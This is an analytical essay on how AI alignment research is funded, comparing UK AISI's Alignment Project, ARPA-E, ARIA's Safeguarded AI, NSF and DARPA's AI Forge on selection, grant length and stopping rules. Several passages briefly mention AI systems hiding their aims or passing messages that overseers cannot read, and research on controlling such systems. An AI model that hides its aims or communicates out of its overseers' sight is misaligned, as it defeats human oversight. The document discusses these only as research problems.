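UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited first-stage applicants to 500 words on the problem and their approach, 500 on deliverables and a timetable, and 200 on the budget, plus a list of their five most relevant pieces of earlier work. Only shortlisted teams wrote a full proposal. As an illustration, if the short form takes 10 hours and a full proposal another 100, applicants spend about 300 hours per award under the two-stage process, compared with nearly 1,500 hours per award if there had been 800 full proposals. A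 short first stage is good for exploration because people with an odd idea lose little time by applying.

The drawback is that AISI made most of its selection decisions on little evidence. It rejected about seven in eight applicants at the first stage and two in five of the rest at the second. Staff had about a week between the deadline and the shortlist, so if most forms arrived near the deadline, they had to read close to a million words in that time. Unsuccessful applicants got no individual feedback, so an economist new to alignment who was rejected at the first stage could not tell whether the idea was bad or the 500 words were unclear.

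According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), applicants had to pass all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to deliver. A brilliant idea therefore couldn't make up for doubtful feasibility, as it could have if AISI had averaged the scores. A bold proposal with a 95% chance of passing each of four criteria and a 50% chance on feasibility would pass all five only about 41% of the time, however valuable it would be if it worked.

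Much therefore depends on how assessors read each criterion. For feasibility, UK AISI asks in *How to apply* for clear objectives, expected outcomes and a realistic route to them within the time and budget. A risky project can meet that test if its objective is to find something out. For example, Silverstein and Ganguli can feasibly discover whether Energy Conserving Descent works at scale, even if the answer is no. An assessor who took "expected outcomes" to mean expected success would reject the same project.

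The innovation criterion calls for originality beyond incremental improvement. Original work is not necessarily risky, so the criterion probably does little to help long shots. No criterion directly covers how large the benefit would be if the idea worked, or what other researchers would learn if it failed.

The actionability criterion looks the least suited to exploration. Applicants had to describe tangible outputs and consider the needs of industry or regulators, which favours work on today's systems, the work companies have most reason to fund themselves. But UK AISI also told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term effects. The funded projects include pure theory, so the assessors seem to have interpreted the criterion broadly.

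AISI's guidance welcomed people who were just beginning to explore alignment, and its eligibility rules admitted start-ups, non-profits and independent researchers. But when asked about career changers, AISI replied that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. Doctoral students could not lead a project unless their university employed them. These terms probably favoured people such as Bergemann and Morris, who are new to alignment but eminent in other fields, and made entry much harder for people new to research.

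Each partner could also score full applications by its own criteria, so a proposal that one funder found dull could still appeal to another. This has much the same effect as a golden ticket. It may be the Project's most useful protection for unusual ideas, though that doesn't seem to have been its purpose.

### Three bets of different sizes

Some of the funded projects are fairly low-risk. John Duchi at Stanford leads a study of what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Developers already train models on people's stated preferences, so almost any careful answer would be useful and publishable.

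His colleague Benjamin Van Roy is formulating a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk. He will almost certainly produce a model, but it may omit whatever turns out to matter when developers train real systems, and it could be years before anyone knows.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has the boldest of the three projects. It is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. According to UK AISI, the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency, or tendency to pursue its own goals, as possible. Another component tracks where web data came from and how much to trust it. The project could fail if a checker with little agency is too weak to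 catch a capable proposer's mistakes, or if the two components work better with messages that people cannot read. If it worked, developers would have a different way to build powerful AI, which would matter much more than a better dataset.

Bengio also sits on the Project's advisory board, which UK AISI says guides the fund's direction and research focus. AISI's rules require it to consider conflicts of interest when assessing applications.

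The order of these three is a matter of judgement, but their range is encouraging. The projects also rest on different assumptions. LawZero's depends on future systems reasoning in readable language, while Van Roy's does not. A fund that recruits from economics, mathematics and cognitive science will probably get some of this variety without planning for it.

### An adviser who also checks progress

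Each shortlisted team worked for about four weeks with a research sponsor, an AISI expert who helped improve the team's methods, plan and budget. After the award, sponsors typically hold monthly calls with the teams they advise. Manso's argument for feedback is especially relevant here, because a mathematician who has never worked on AI may not know whether a promising theorem applies to any real system.

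The Project also offers more cloud computing than most academics can get, and applicants could ask for dedicated hardware if their work needed extra security. Computing power lets a small team test an idea at a scale large enough to give a meaningful result.

AISI kept sponsors off the final selection panel so that they couldn't favour proposals they had helped to write, but after the award the sponsor both advises the team and reviews its progress. The sponsor's view may affect the next payment, so a researcher whose experiment is going badly has a reason to hide this from the person best placed to help. AISI could reduce the problem by having someone else handle the progress reports.

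The sponsors could also make the portfolio more uniform. One team of experts helped shape all 101 full proposals, so if those experts share a view of how future AI will work, the winning proposals will partly reflect it.

### One year by default

UK AISI expects most projects to last between 6 and 24 months, with a default of one year. It recommended four to six months for grants that it funds alone. Even a 24-month project would last at most half as long as HHMI's investigators took to start outperforming their peers.

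A short grant may matter less than this comparison suggests. Myers and Tham found that length by itself barely changed professors' stated willingness to take risks, and a tenured professor with three other grants probably loses little from a one-year award. Non-profit staff whose jobs depend on the grant probably lose more. If they applied for renewal a year before the grant ended, as R01 holders usually do, they would have to apply on the first day of a one-year award.

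Hiring shortens the time further. UK AISI wanted projects to begin about two weeks after the agreement was signed, and a webinar participant complained that this left no time to recruit anyone. AISI answered that applicants could build recruitment into their timetable and that it would allow later starts where possible. It also said the money could pay doctoral students for their work on the project but was not meant to cover a full four-year doctorate.

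In Manso's model, a period is the time it takes to learn whether a method works, which varies with the kind of research. An experimenter who tests training methods on existing models might learn that in six weeks and try several methods in a year, while a theorist might need three years for one. The one-year default therefore leaves room for exploration in experimental work but very little in theoretical work, even though AISI is neutral between the two.

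Even the experimenter benefits only if they can try something different after a first attempt fails. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the projects DSIT pays for come under its *Grant Funding Agreement*. Recipients may not change the funded work without DSIT's written agreement, while DSIT can change the scope or the amount on reasonable notice. That removes the freedom to switch after a failure, on which Manso's case for exploring depends. Capecchi, who spent his NIH grant against his reviewers' advice, might well have breached a contract like this one.

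### Who carries the cost, and who carries the failure?

The Project pays monthly in arrears, and each payment depends on a milestone report. AISI's smaller Challenge Fund has the same terms, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. Under the DSIT contract, a recipient claims for January by about the middle of February, and the department pays within 30 days of approving the claim. Even with instant approval, the money could arrive as late as mid-March. By then, a team that spends £450,000 a year has spent about £94,000 of its own money.

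A team of two is unlikely to have that much in reserve, yet AISI told teams of one or two that they could apply. AISI can make one payment in advance in exceptional circumstances, and it sometimes matches independent researchers with a host organisation, which could presumably carry the cost for them. Making the advance payment routine for small organisations would cost very little, because the department would pay the money anyway. On a £450,000 annual budget, two months in advance is £75,000.

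Milestones discourage risky research less if they require teams to report on their work rather than achieve particular results. AISI asks for "milestone-based reporting", and at the end it checks whether the team has met all the agreed outcomes. The effect on risk-taking therefore depends on which outcomes each team and its sponsor agreed at the start.

The contract's terms for failure are much harsher than HHMI's were. DSIT reviews each grant monthly, and after any review it can cut the money, redefine the performance measures or require a plan for improvement. If it thinks a recipient has not made satisfactory progress, it can stop paying and demand back some or all of what it has already paid, though it must first offer a chance to fix any problem it considers fixable. Either side can also end the grant without giving a reason, on 30 working days' notice (about six weeks), which DSIT shortened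 for the Alignment Project from the three months in its standard text. HHMI, by contrast, gave scientists who lost their appointments two more years of funding. DSIT will not pay the cost of laying off staff.

UK AISI ends the agreement if the lead researcher moves to another university, because the contract is with the institution. This rule affects early-career researchers most, since they move most often.

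Officials will probably use these powers rarely. Lawyers write such clauses with fraud and insolvency in mind, and officials are unlikely to sue a university over a null result. Other partners' contracts may also have different terms. But the threat alone can discourage exploration, as it did in the lemonade experiment. A professor may never read the contract, but the director of a six-person non-profit will, because a demand for repayment could close the organisation.

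UK AISI said that if a team cannot finish its project, a formal review will follow, and the funders may stop the money or request a partial refund unless there are valid reasons. It did not say whether "the idea turned out to be wrong" is a valid reason. The contract should include a sentence saying that a team that tests its idea as agreed has completed the project, whatever the result. DSIT already helps research grant recipients in other ways, by letting them spend the money on publishing their results and writing their next grant proposals.

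### The case for these terms

A government department has to account for its money in ways that a private foundation does not. DSIT can audit recipients for seven years after a grant ends, and these can include foreign institutions and start-ups with no history of handling public funds. Paying in arrears limits the loss if one of them collapses. These are good reasons for arrears and audits but weaker ones for six weeks' notice, since the NIH's MIRA programme, which also spends public money, generally promises not to end an award at renewal.

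Urgency is another reason. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, said at the launch that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough", according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. A funder who believes that cannot wait until 2031 for the results of a five-year project.

The best defence of short grants may be that the field is young. AISI had few established alignment researchers to choose from, so it needed a cheap way to find out who was good, and short grants to many people provide one. They also fund more attempts. Suppose a year of work costs £450,000 and each one-year project has an independent 3% chance of producing a method that lasts. Spending £27 million on these projects would give an 84% chance of at least one success. The table shows what chance of success longer projects would need to match that with the same money.

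| Length of each grant | Projects the fund can afford | Chance of success each would need |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 60 | 3.0% |
| Two years | 30 | 5.9% |
| Three years | 20 | 8.7% |
| Five years | 12 | 14.1% |

A five-year project would have to be nearly five times as likely to succeed as a one-year project. Extra time alone probably wouldn't improve the odds that much for work that moves quickly, but it quite plausibly could for theory that nobody could finish in a year. A fund made up only of one-year grants would miss that theory entirely.

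AISI could mix short and long grants by funding sixty projects for a year each, then funding the ten whose teams had learned the most for several more years, including any that had learned their first idea was wrong. This would combine the breadth of short grants with the time that long ones allow. But it only works if money is available after the first year and researchers know that it will be.

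### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 the UK government said that a second round would open that summer, and UK AISI repeated this to researchers in March. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said instead that AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to run further academic grant programmes.

AISI gave no reason in the notice, but the same page lists first-round awards of over £27 million, which is the whole fund, so a second round would have needed new money. If AISI means "academic" strictly, the next scheme could exclude the non-profits and independent researchers whom the first round admitted.

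The change hurts both funded teams and unsuccessful applicants. If a typical project began in early 2026 and runs for the default year, its money will run out in early 2027, and laboratories that lose funding between grants find it harder to keep skilled staff. AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for a future round. They include 41 shortlisted teams that worked on their plans with a sponsor, and AISI's own experts have already spent time on that advice.

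The largest effect may be on people who have not applied yet. An economist considering five years of alignment work has to guess whether anyone will fund years two to five. Manso's argument for tolerating early failure depends on the researcher believing in a later reward, which is harder when a funder has announced a round and then withdrawn it. Short grants do little harm to people who can count on another, but when grants last one year by default and further funding is uncertain, researchers have good reason to choose projects they can finish in a year.

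The October 2026 budget package has since given AISI an extra £120 million, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing new AI systems, for research and for developing technical standards. The description does not mention grants, so it fits AISI's in-house work better than a fund for outsiders. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) lists the £120 million without a further breakdown, alongside a separate £60 million for AI research and procurement contracts.

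"Research" can include grants, so AISI may still use some of the money for them. Repeating the first round at full size would cost £27 million, a little under a quarter of the new money. Extending the ten most promising projects for two years at £450,000 a year each would cost £9 million.

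## What happens when a programme director can stop or redirect the work?

DSIT's contract lets officials cut off an alignment grant, though they will probably do so rarely. Some other public agencies give one person that power and expect them to use it.

These agencies follow the model of the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the US defence department set up in 1958. Now called DARPA, it had about $3 billion for outside research in 2018, and historians credit it with a part in creating the internet and the personal computer. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes how DARPA and ARPA-E, the US energy department's version, which dates from 2009, operate. Both agencies hire scientists and engineers from universities, companies and government for a few years and give them unusual authority. A programme director picks a neglected technical problem,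 persuades the agency's leaders to fund work on it, and chooses the teams. The director then steers, extends or ends their projects. At ARPA-E, a programme might give ten teams $3 million each, and designing it can take half of a director's three-year term.

Giving a director this power is almost the reverse of HHMI's approach, which leaves scientists free to change direction. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge that, on Manso's theory, taking that freedom away should discourage exploration. They argue that under the ARPA model the director does the exploring, by choosing an unproven field and backing rival approaches to it. A director can lose several projects and still run a successful programme, but a team whose project ends early loses its income even if the programme does well.

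This way of funding research also suits some problems better than others. According to Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, the goal should be practical and measurable, the technology should exist but be largely unexplored, and companies should face obstacles to developing it. ARPA-E's 2010 programme on storing electricity, for example, asked for designs that could plausibly cost $100 per kilowatt-hour. Much of alignment research has no comparable target, and an AI model can score better on a test of honesty without becoming more honest. A director without a good measure of progress has to rely on personal judgement, and may well stop the projects that are hardest to understand.

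### Overruling the reviewers

DARPA has rarely opened its archives, so most of the quantitative evidence comes from ARPA-E. ARPA-E asks outside experts to score proposals, but its directors need not follow the scores. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) compared the directors' choices with the ones a ranking by score would have produced.

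One study examined 1,216 proposals to ARPA-E from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31%. Among the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% would not have been selected under a ranking by average score. Programme directors tended to choose proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly, and a low score from another reviewer made little difference. This is roughly how a golden ticket works, except that the director decides which reviewer's enthusiasm counts.

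Projects that would have been rejected based on their average scores did about as well as the others at producing a paper, a patent application or commercial progress. But these estimates are imprecise, and for papers the plausible range runs from about 20 percentage points worse to 9 points better. Projects that would have been rejected based on their lowest score were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application. Goldstein and Kearney also couldn't observe what the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down would have achieved. The results suggest that directors can overrule reviewers without making short-term results obviously worse, but not that they find more breakthroughs, which in energy may take decades to appear.

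### Directors extend projects more often than they end them

ARPA-E's founding law obliges directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations. Teams agree on technical milestones before they start and report every quarter, and ARPA-E (2024) expects each review meeting to cover every milestone due by then. The director rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed critical ones and may not recover.

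*An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), by the US National Academies, reports that 55% of quarterly ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. Only 25 of 440 completed projects (5.7%) had ended early. Directors were much more likely to give a project extra time or money than to end it early. Projects gained an average of half a year and $0.2 million, on an average award of $2.3 million.

Ending projects therefore saved ARPA-E little. If the 25 projects were of average size and stopped halfway, the saving was about 3% of the total budget. HHMI, which is known for its patience, declined to renew 15.5% of its investigators at their first review. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because HHMI was deciding whether to fund another five years, but ARPA-E clearly isn't quick to end projects.

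Directors had much of their influence by changing the plan. At least 45% of projects gained or lost a milestone during the work. When a team misses a milestone, the director tries to find out what the team learned and may lower the target, postpone it or drop it. The director may also make the next target harder if a team succeeds easily.

Projects in trouble often recovered. After a red quarter, 34% of projects improved to yellow or green in the next. If each rating depended only on the one before, about three-quarters of red projects would no longer be red a year later. That probably overstates the recovery, because a project that ends while red has no next rating, and because a director can improve a project's rating by easing its milestones. Even so, some projects recovered after several red quarters in a row and ran to their planned end. A rule that ended every project after two red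 quarters would have stopped them early. ARPA-E has no such rule, so a director can make allowances, for example when a lead researcher is ill.

Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found in *Know when to fold 'em* that directors changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that directors cut back were less likely to produce early results than other projects that ended up a similar size. The directors may have correctly spotted weak projects, or the cuts may have damaged good ones, and no experiment has tested which explanation is right.

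Because directors leave after about three years, 70% of projects had at least one change of director. The National Academies found no link between such changes and a project's final rating or its chance of ending early. This is reassuring for agencies with high turnover, though directors assign the ratings themselves.

The evidence on ARPA-E's wider results is favourable but can't isolate the effect of stopping rules. Companies that won its money in 2010 later patented at about twice the rate of similar clean-technology companies, Anna Goldstein told Federal News Network. She was surprised that the patents didn't bring in more private investment. The evidence also comes from a small group of people. Goldstein and Kearney were consultants to the National Academies review, and Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E companies.

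### ARIA's bet on mathematical guarantees

ARIA, the British agency built on the ARPA model, applied that model to AI safety in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent five years developing a mathematical approach to making AI trustworthy. According to Ammann in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Dalrymple originally set out to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees of safety. He hoped that success would build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

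Suppose operators want an AI system to help balance an electricity grid. Experts first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must not happen, or may happen only with a tiny probability. The AI system then proposes a way to run the grid, together with a proof that it meets the specification. A small, simple program checks the proof, and the operators use only proposals that pass. Finding a proof can be extremely hard but checking one is much easier, so the operators have to trust the checker, the model and the specification, but not the AI. If the model of the grid is inaccurate, the proof gives much less assurance.

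The programme had three technical areas. Teams in the first would build tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Teams in the second would use machine learning to develop AI systems that could work with those tools. Teams in the third would apply the approach to real problems, such as pharmaceutical supply chains.

### Cancelling an £18 million award

ARIA set aside £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, for a single grant to a non-profit that would lead the machine-learning area. According to *Safeguarded AI*, an archived ARIA funding page, ARIA first funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. ARIA wanted the proposals to cover the new organisation's mission, governance, security, recruitment and fundraising as well as its research. It published the call for the main grant in June 2025.

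In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills the grant would have paid a team to develop. He had told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants, but it hadn't occurred to him that he could cancel the competition until ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed.

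Evidence available at the time supports the decision. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a later call for proposals, cites a 2025 test in which off-the-shelf language models had to write programs and prove that the programs met a specification. Without a specialised £18 million laboratory, the models succeeded in 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs, and 27% of tasks in Lean, a proof checker that mathematicians also use.

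ARIA then dropped the planned second stage of the applications area, according to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page. ARIA let all the first-stage projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well. Contracts for the tools did not change. Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it since before it began, took over as director.

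### From guarantees for AI to cyber defence

In her thesis, Ammann moves the £18 million into the tools and focuses the applications first on cybersecurity. She says the programme changed course because AI had advanced faster than Dalrymple expected and countries had become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. The programme ends in late 2027.

In May 2026 ARIA opened a £20 million call for software that its makers can prove is secure. It planned to give three to six teams around £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build critical components, such as the program that controls remote logins to a server. A separate team would try to break the components. Such proofs used to take far too much work for general use. For seL4, the core of an operating system, they took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. ARIA is betting that AI can reduce the work enough to make these proofs practical.

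The work runs in eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building and proving its software, and the attackers then have a week to break it. In the last week the team studies the attack and agrees a new target with ARIA. A team that starts in September 2026 and finishes in November 2027 has time for about eight cycles. Manso's case for exploring depends on the freedom to switch, and the timetable gives teams a version of it. A team that misses one target can choose another without applying for a new grant, although ARIA has to approve the choice.

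Cybersecurity also gives the director a quick and fairly objective test, which most alignment work lacks, and Dalrymple named faster feedback as one reason for the change. But a director whose programme ends in 2027, like a researcher facing renewal in two years, has an incentive to prefer work that shows results in time. The cyber projects are technically ambitious, but they move away from the original question. A verified firewall can protect a power station from attackers, including those who use AI, but it doesn't make any AI model behave as its developers intend.

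The tools are closer to alignment, since they could let people check AI-written code without trusting the AI that wrote it. Ammann says their benefit still depends on how reliable and aligned the AI systems are, and she lists as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The programme therefore depends on other people's alignment research.

Every project in an ARPA-style programme also depends on its director's view of the future. When Dalrymple's expectations about AI changed, ARIA reshaped all three technical areas of his programme within months. ARPA-E spreads the risk that a director's view is wrong across about 15 directors at a time, each with a different programme. A small alignment fund might have only one or two, and would benefit from choosing directors who disagree about how AI will develop.

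### Who paid for the change of course?

The change cost ARIA little because, although it had paid for the preparatory grants, it had not committed the £18 million. A few months later it might have had to choose between closing a brand-new organisation and continuing to fund work it no longer wanted. Dalrymple's account also suggests that someone should ask, before each large commitment, whether the agency would still launch the competition today, since even a director with the authority to stop it had not seen that as an option.

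The preparatory teams were paid for their time, but anyone who applied without a preparatory grant would have worked unpaid. Designing a whole organisation can also mean lining up staff and donors. ARIA's account of the decision does not mention compensation. Paying £100,000 to each of five finalists would have cost less than 3% of the £18 million.

Such payments would not have weakened anyone's incentives. These applicants had not failed, and no effort of theirs could have slowed the AI companies down, so the usual worry that people paid after a failure will stop trying does not apply. A funder can be generous when outside events overtake a project, because nobody can cause those events to collect the money.

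ARIA now warns applicants more clearly. For the round of the cyber call that closed on 31 October 2026, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* told them that ARIA might make no awards, pause the call or close it early. Warning them is fairer than surprising them, but it gives them another reason not to apply. The five-page limit on proposals probably helps more, because applicants who get nothing lose less time.

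Researchers also need to believe that a funder will stop projects for scientific reasons. In April 2026 the US energy department told Congress that it would keep or modify 1,951 of 2,271 projects it had reviewed, while over 300 earlier terminations stood. Shah reports in *What Exactly Does “Rescoping” Mean?* that the department has asked some teams to change their awards to fit the administration's priorities, for example by cutting work on solar power. ARPA-E directors redirect projects in much the same way, but to solve technical problems. If an agency published its reason for ending each project early, researchers could more easily tell technical decisions from political ones.

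### When does a stopping rule help?

With the sixty project-years from the earlier example, a funder can guarantee three years to twenty projects, or start thirty and stop half after one year. Suppose one idea in twenty is good, and a good idea succeeds only if it gets all three years. The table shows the expected number of successes, which depends on how well the funder recognises good ideas in the review after the first year.

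| Terms | Projects started | Review keeps every good idea | Review keeps 80% of good ideas | Review is no better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years guaranteed | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Half stopped after one year | 30 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Half stopped, but with another year's money for those teams | 24 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| Half stopped, and the threat deters a third of the good ideas | 30 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

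Stopping half the projects is worthwhile only if the review keeps more than two-thirds of the good ideas. That seems achievable for experiments on existing models, where the first results arrive in weeks, but much harder for slow work. HHMI's investigators showed no lead for the first three years, so an early review of their output might have done no better than chance.

In the last row of the table, the threat of being stopped leads researchers to propose safer work, and a third of the good ideas are never submitted. Even a perfect review then leaves the funder no better off than if it had guaranteed everyone three years of funding. Nobody has measured how many bold proposals a stopping rule deters. In the lemonade experiment, the threat of termination cut early exploration by more than two-fifths. A laboratory game is a poor guide to the size of the effect among scientists, but the danger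 is clearly not trivial.

Giving stopped teams another year's money means starting six fewer projects, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the number of good proposals by more than a quarter. In the lemonade experiment, compensation raised early exploration by almost exactly a quarter. Covering only salaries for six months would cost much less and might reassure people nearly as well.

Under Tony Tether, its director from 2001, DARPA made more use of "go/no-go" milestones, which end a project if the team misses them. The share of its money going to academic researchers fell by half, although its total funding stayed the same. The milestones may have contributed to this fall, but they may not be the main reason, because Tether was also steering the agency towards military applications.

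### Dropping the idea but keeping the researcher

A programme director can end a failed project and move its team to a new one within weeks, which a peer-review panel can't easily do. ARPA-E's directors already rewrite milestones mid-project, and ARIA's cyber teams expect to choose new targets. Failure is much less frightening for a team that can count on the director to move it to new work. A funder could promise in the grant that a team whose idea fails will have a fixed period, with salaries paid, to propose another. It could reserve outright termination for teams that don't do the work or that hide their results.

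The director would still need to fit the reviews to the work. Reviews every eight weeks could suit experimenters, but theorists would spend a lot of time preparing for them and would soon learn to choose problems they could finish between reviews. For theoretical work, a director could set a single decision date two years ahead and, in the meantime, offer advice that doesn't affect funding.

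## How do the other government programmes compare?

Governments have also run several smaller programmes. The one with the longest grants, run by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), has closed. In 2023 it offered $20 million over two years for research on making AI systems safe. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave NSF $5 million for the programme. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), allowed teams to request up to $800,000 over three years or up to $1.5 million over four. These were standard grants, in which NSF agrees to provide a fixed sum for a fixed period and makes no commitment to further funding.

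Every applicant wrote a full proposal of up to 15 pages, because there was no short first stage. NSF usually sends a proposal to three to ten outside experts, and one of its own scientists then recommends whether to fund it. Applicants receive the experts' reviews word for word, without names, so a rejected newcomer could see what was wrong with the idea, unlike rejected applicants to the Alignment Project. Open Philanthropy's staff could watch the process but not vote, whereas the Alignment Project's partners can score full applications by their own criteria.

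### What NSF accepted as evidence of safety

A learning-enabled system is anything with a part that learns from data, from a chatbot to a self-driving car. NSF wanted rigorous evidence that the whole system would be safe, and it told applicants what such evidence had to contain. They had to:

- state in plain English what safety meant for their system, as a mathematical property or as something they could test
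- explain why that property was critical
- list the conditions under which it would hold
- offer a method for measuring how far the system had it
- show that the method worked, through simulations, prototypes and real systems

Applicants also had to justify their choice of components. NSF returned proposals unread if they were missing even one of the four sections covering these points. Teams asking for the larger grants had to run experiments on a real system.

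These demands are manageable for a self-driving car. A team can define safety as never coming within a metre of a pedestrian, assume that pedestrians move below a certain speed, and test the car against that rule in a simulator. The demands are much harder to meet for a team that wants to know whether a language model hides its aims, because nobody has a precise, agreed definition of honesty for a language model. Finding one might be the whole point of an exploratory project, but NSF was asking for it at the start.

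In 2023 NSF funded 11 projects for $10.9 million, or about $1 million each, and the list leans towards machines whose safety is easier to define. Five of NSF's published summaries concern self-driving cars, robots, power grids or other autonomous systems. Only two are clearly about AI that generates text or other content. One, at Harvard, set out to develop mathematically rigorous ways to deploy tools like ChatGPT so that they behave as intended. The other, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, is developing algorithms that check and enforce limits on what a model generates.

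Timing and applicants' experience may explain this more than the rules do. ChatGPT had been out for only six months at the first deadline, and engineers who already worked on safe control of vehicles and robots were better prepared to apply. NSF also accepted tests in place of proofs. Still, Van Roy's Alignment Project grant, for a general theory of how training could produce a catastrophically misaligned system, would have been hard to fit under NSF's headings.

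NSF's requirement to list the conditions under which safety holds covered only the environment in which a system would operate. Other funders could adapt it to find out which of their projects share an assumption about future AI models.

The second deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call. A four-year project from the first round could run until late 2027. Within 120 days of finishing, each team must write a short public report on the project's outcomes, which NSF posts exactly as submitted. This is a simple way to get failures on the record, though teams may play down their own.

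### AI Forge: the same money in a quarter of the time

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a new AI research programme led by DARPA (DARPA, 2026). DARPA's partners in the resulting programme, AI Forge, are NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. AI Forge funds university research on three subjects: interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. Interpretability means making the behaviour and decisions of AI systems understandable to people. AI control, as NSF defines it, covers tools that give verifiable evidence that a model stays within bounds, and groundwork for keeping human control over more capable models. Adversarial robustness means resistance to deliberate attack, and NSF had excluded this subject from its 2023 call.

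In June 2026 DARPA asked universities to register their interest in its AI Forge scheme, and nearly 130 replied, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*. The request, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), describes "high-risk, high-reward" projects that cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year. The ceiling for the first cycle was $1.5 million, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page by the company that runs the scheme's online platform. Teams submit a five-page summary, and a governing council invites some to present at a Pitch Day. The winners sign a subcontract with Riverside Research, which administers the scheme, and have 12 months to do the work before they demonstrate their results to the council.

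NSF's larger grants had the same $1.5 million ceiling, but teams had four years to spend the money. Spending it in one year takes a large team, and under AI Forge's rules the team should be more or less complete when the award is made. A laboratory with a dozen staff can manage that, but a mathematician who is new to AI probably can't, and a theorist would struggle to find a use for the money. The demonstration at the end also favours ideas that will have something to show after 12 months, so the "high-risk" label is doubtful.

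Some of the terms do help exploration. Teams request computing power separately, so it does not come out of the $1.5 million. The organisers expect to open a new cycle about every six months, and a rejected team can revise its idea and resubmit it if it fits the new cycle's topics. Rejection therefore delays a researcher by about half a year, compared with two years for some applicants to the European Research Council.

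Each university may enter only one proposal per cycle, and its administration has to endorse it. This stops a few famous universities from taking most of the awards, but it also moves part of the selection inside each university, where a junior researcher with an odd idea has to win the slot over every established professor who wants it. Because alignment researchers are not spread evenly across American universities, the rule may also exclude the second-best idea at one university in favour of a weaker one elsewhere. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead a project.

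The research questions came from a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and more than fifteen chief AI officers from defence, intelligence and other parts of government. Companies know a lot about where their models fail, and their involvement may give academics access to models they could not otherwise study. But a company is unlikely to suggest a study that could embarrass it. Its rivals should still be able to use the results, because DARPA wants teams to share their work under open-source licences.

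In late August 2026 GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. The first cycle has closed, and GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* sets out the questions for the second, including how to verify scientific work by AI systems that know more than the people checking it, and how to control AI systems that carry out research on their own. Both are central problems in alignment, so the scheme is more relevant to the field than its focus on national security suggests, but a year is a very short time to work on either.

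### Other American money

A month before the Action Plan, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposed a research consortium led jointly by DARPA and NSF, much like AI Forge. It also proposed that NSF make small, quick grants, chosen by researchers serving fixed terms as programme managers. AI Forge has nothing like this. NSF used to make quick exploratory grants, and Kraprayoon cites a finding that more than 10% of the funded projects led to transformative results. That rate is hard to interpret without a figure for ordinary grants judged in the same way, though it would be impressive for small grants.

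Kraprayoon suggests that agencies could move 5% to 10% of their existing AI research money into safety and security. NSF spends over $700 million a year on AI, according to its *Super Intelligence* (a September 2026 presidential order directed the agency to adopt that term). At NSF alone, this would provide $35 million to $70 million a year, compared with the $10 million a year the agency offered in 2023.

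Other new federal AI programmes have mostly had aims other than alignment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, put $20 million into two AI centres for manufacturing and cybersecurity, according to Manufacturing Dive. NIST also planned to spend up to $70 million over five years on an institute for AI in manufacturing. It describes CAISI's work as testing models and developing best practices. NSF has launched X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative for big scientific bets, and *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026) calls it the first of its kind in the federal government. An alignment team might be able to win money from X-Labs, but the initiative is for science in general.

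### Britain's smaller schemes

AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, focused more on AI's effects on institutions and infrastructure than on the behaviour of AI models. It paid up to £200,000 for 12 months of work. AISI reports in *Strengthening AI resilience* that it chose 20 projects from more than 300 applications, a success rate below 7%. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI made the final choice.

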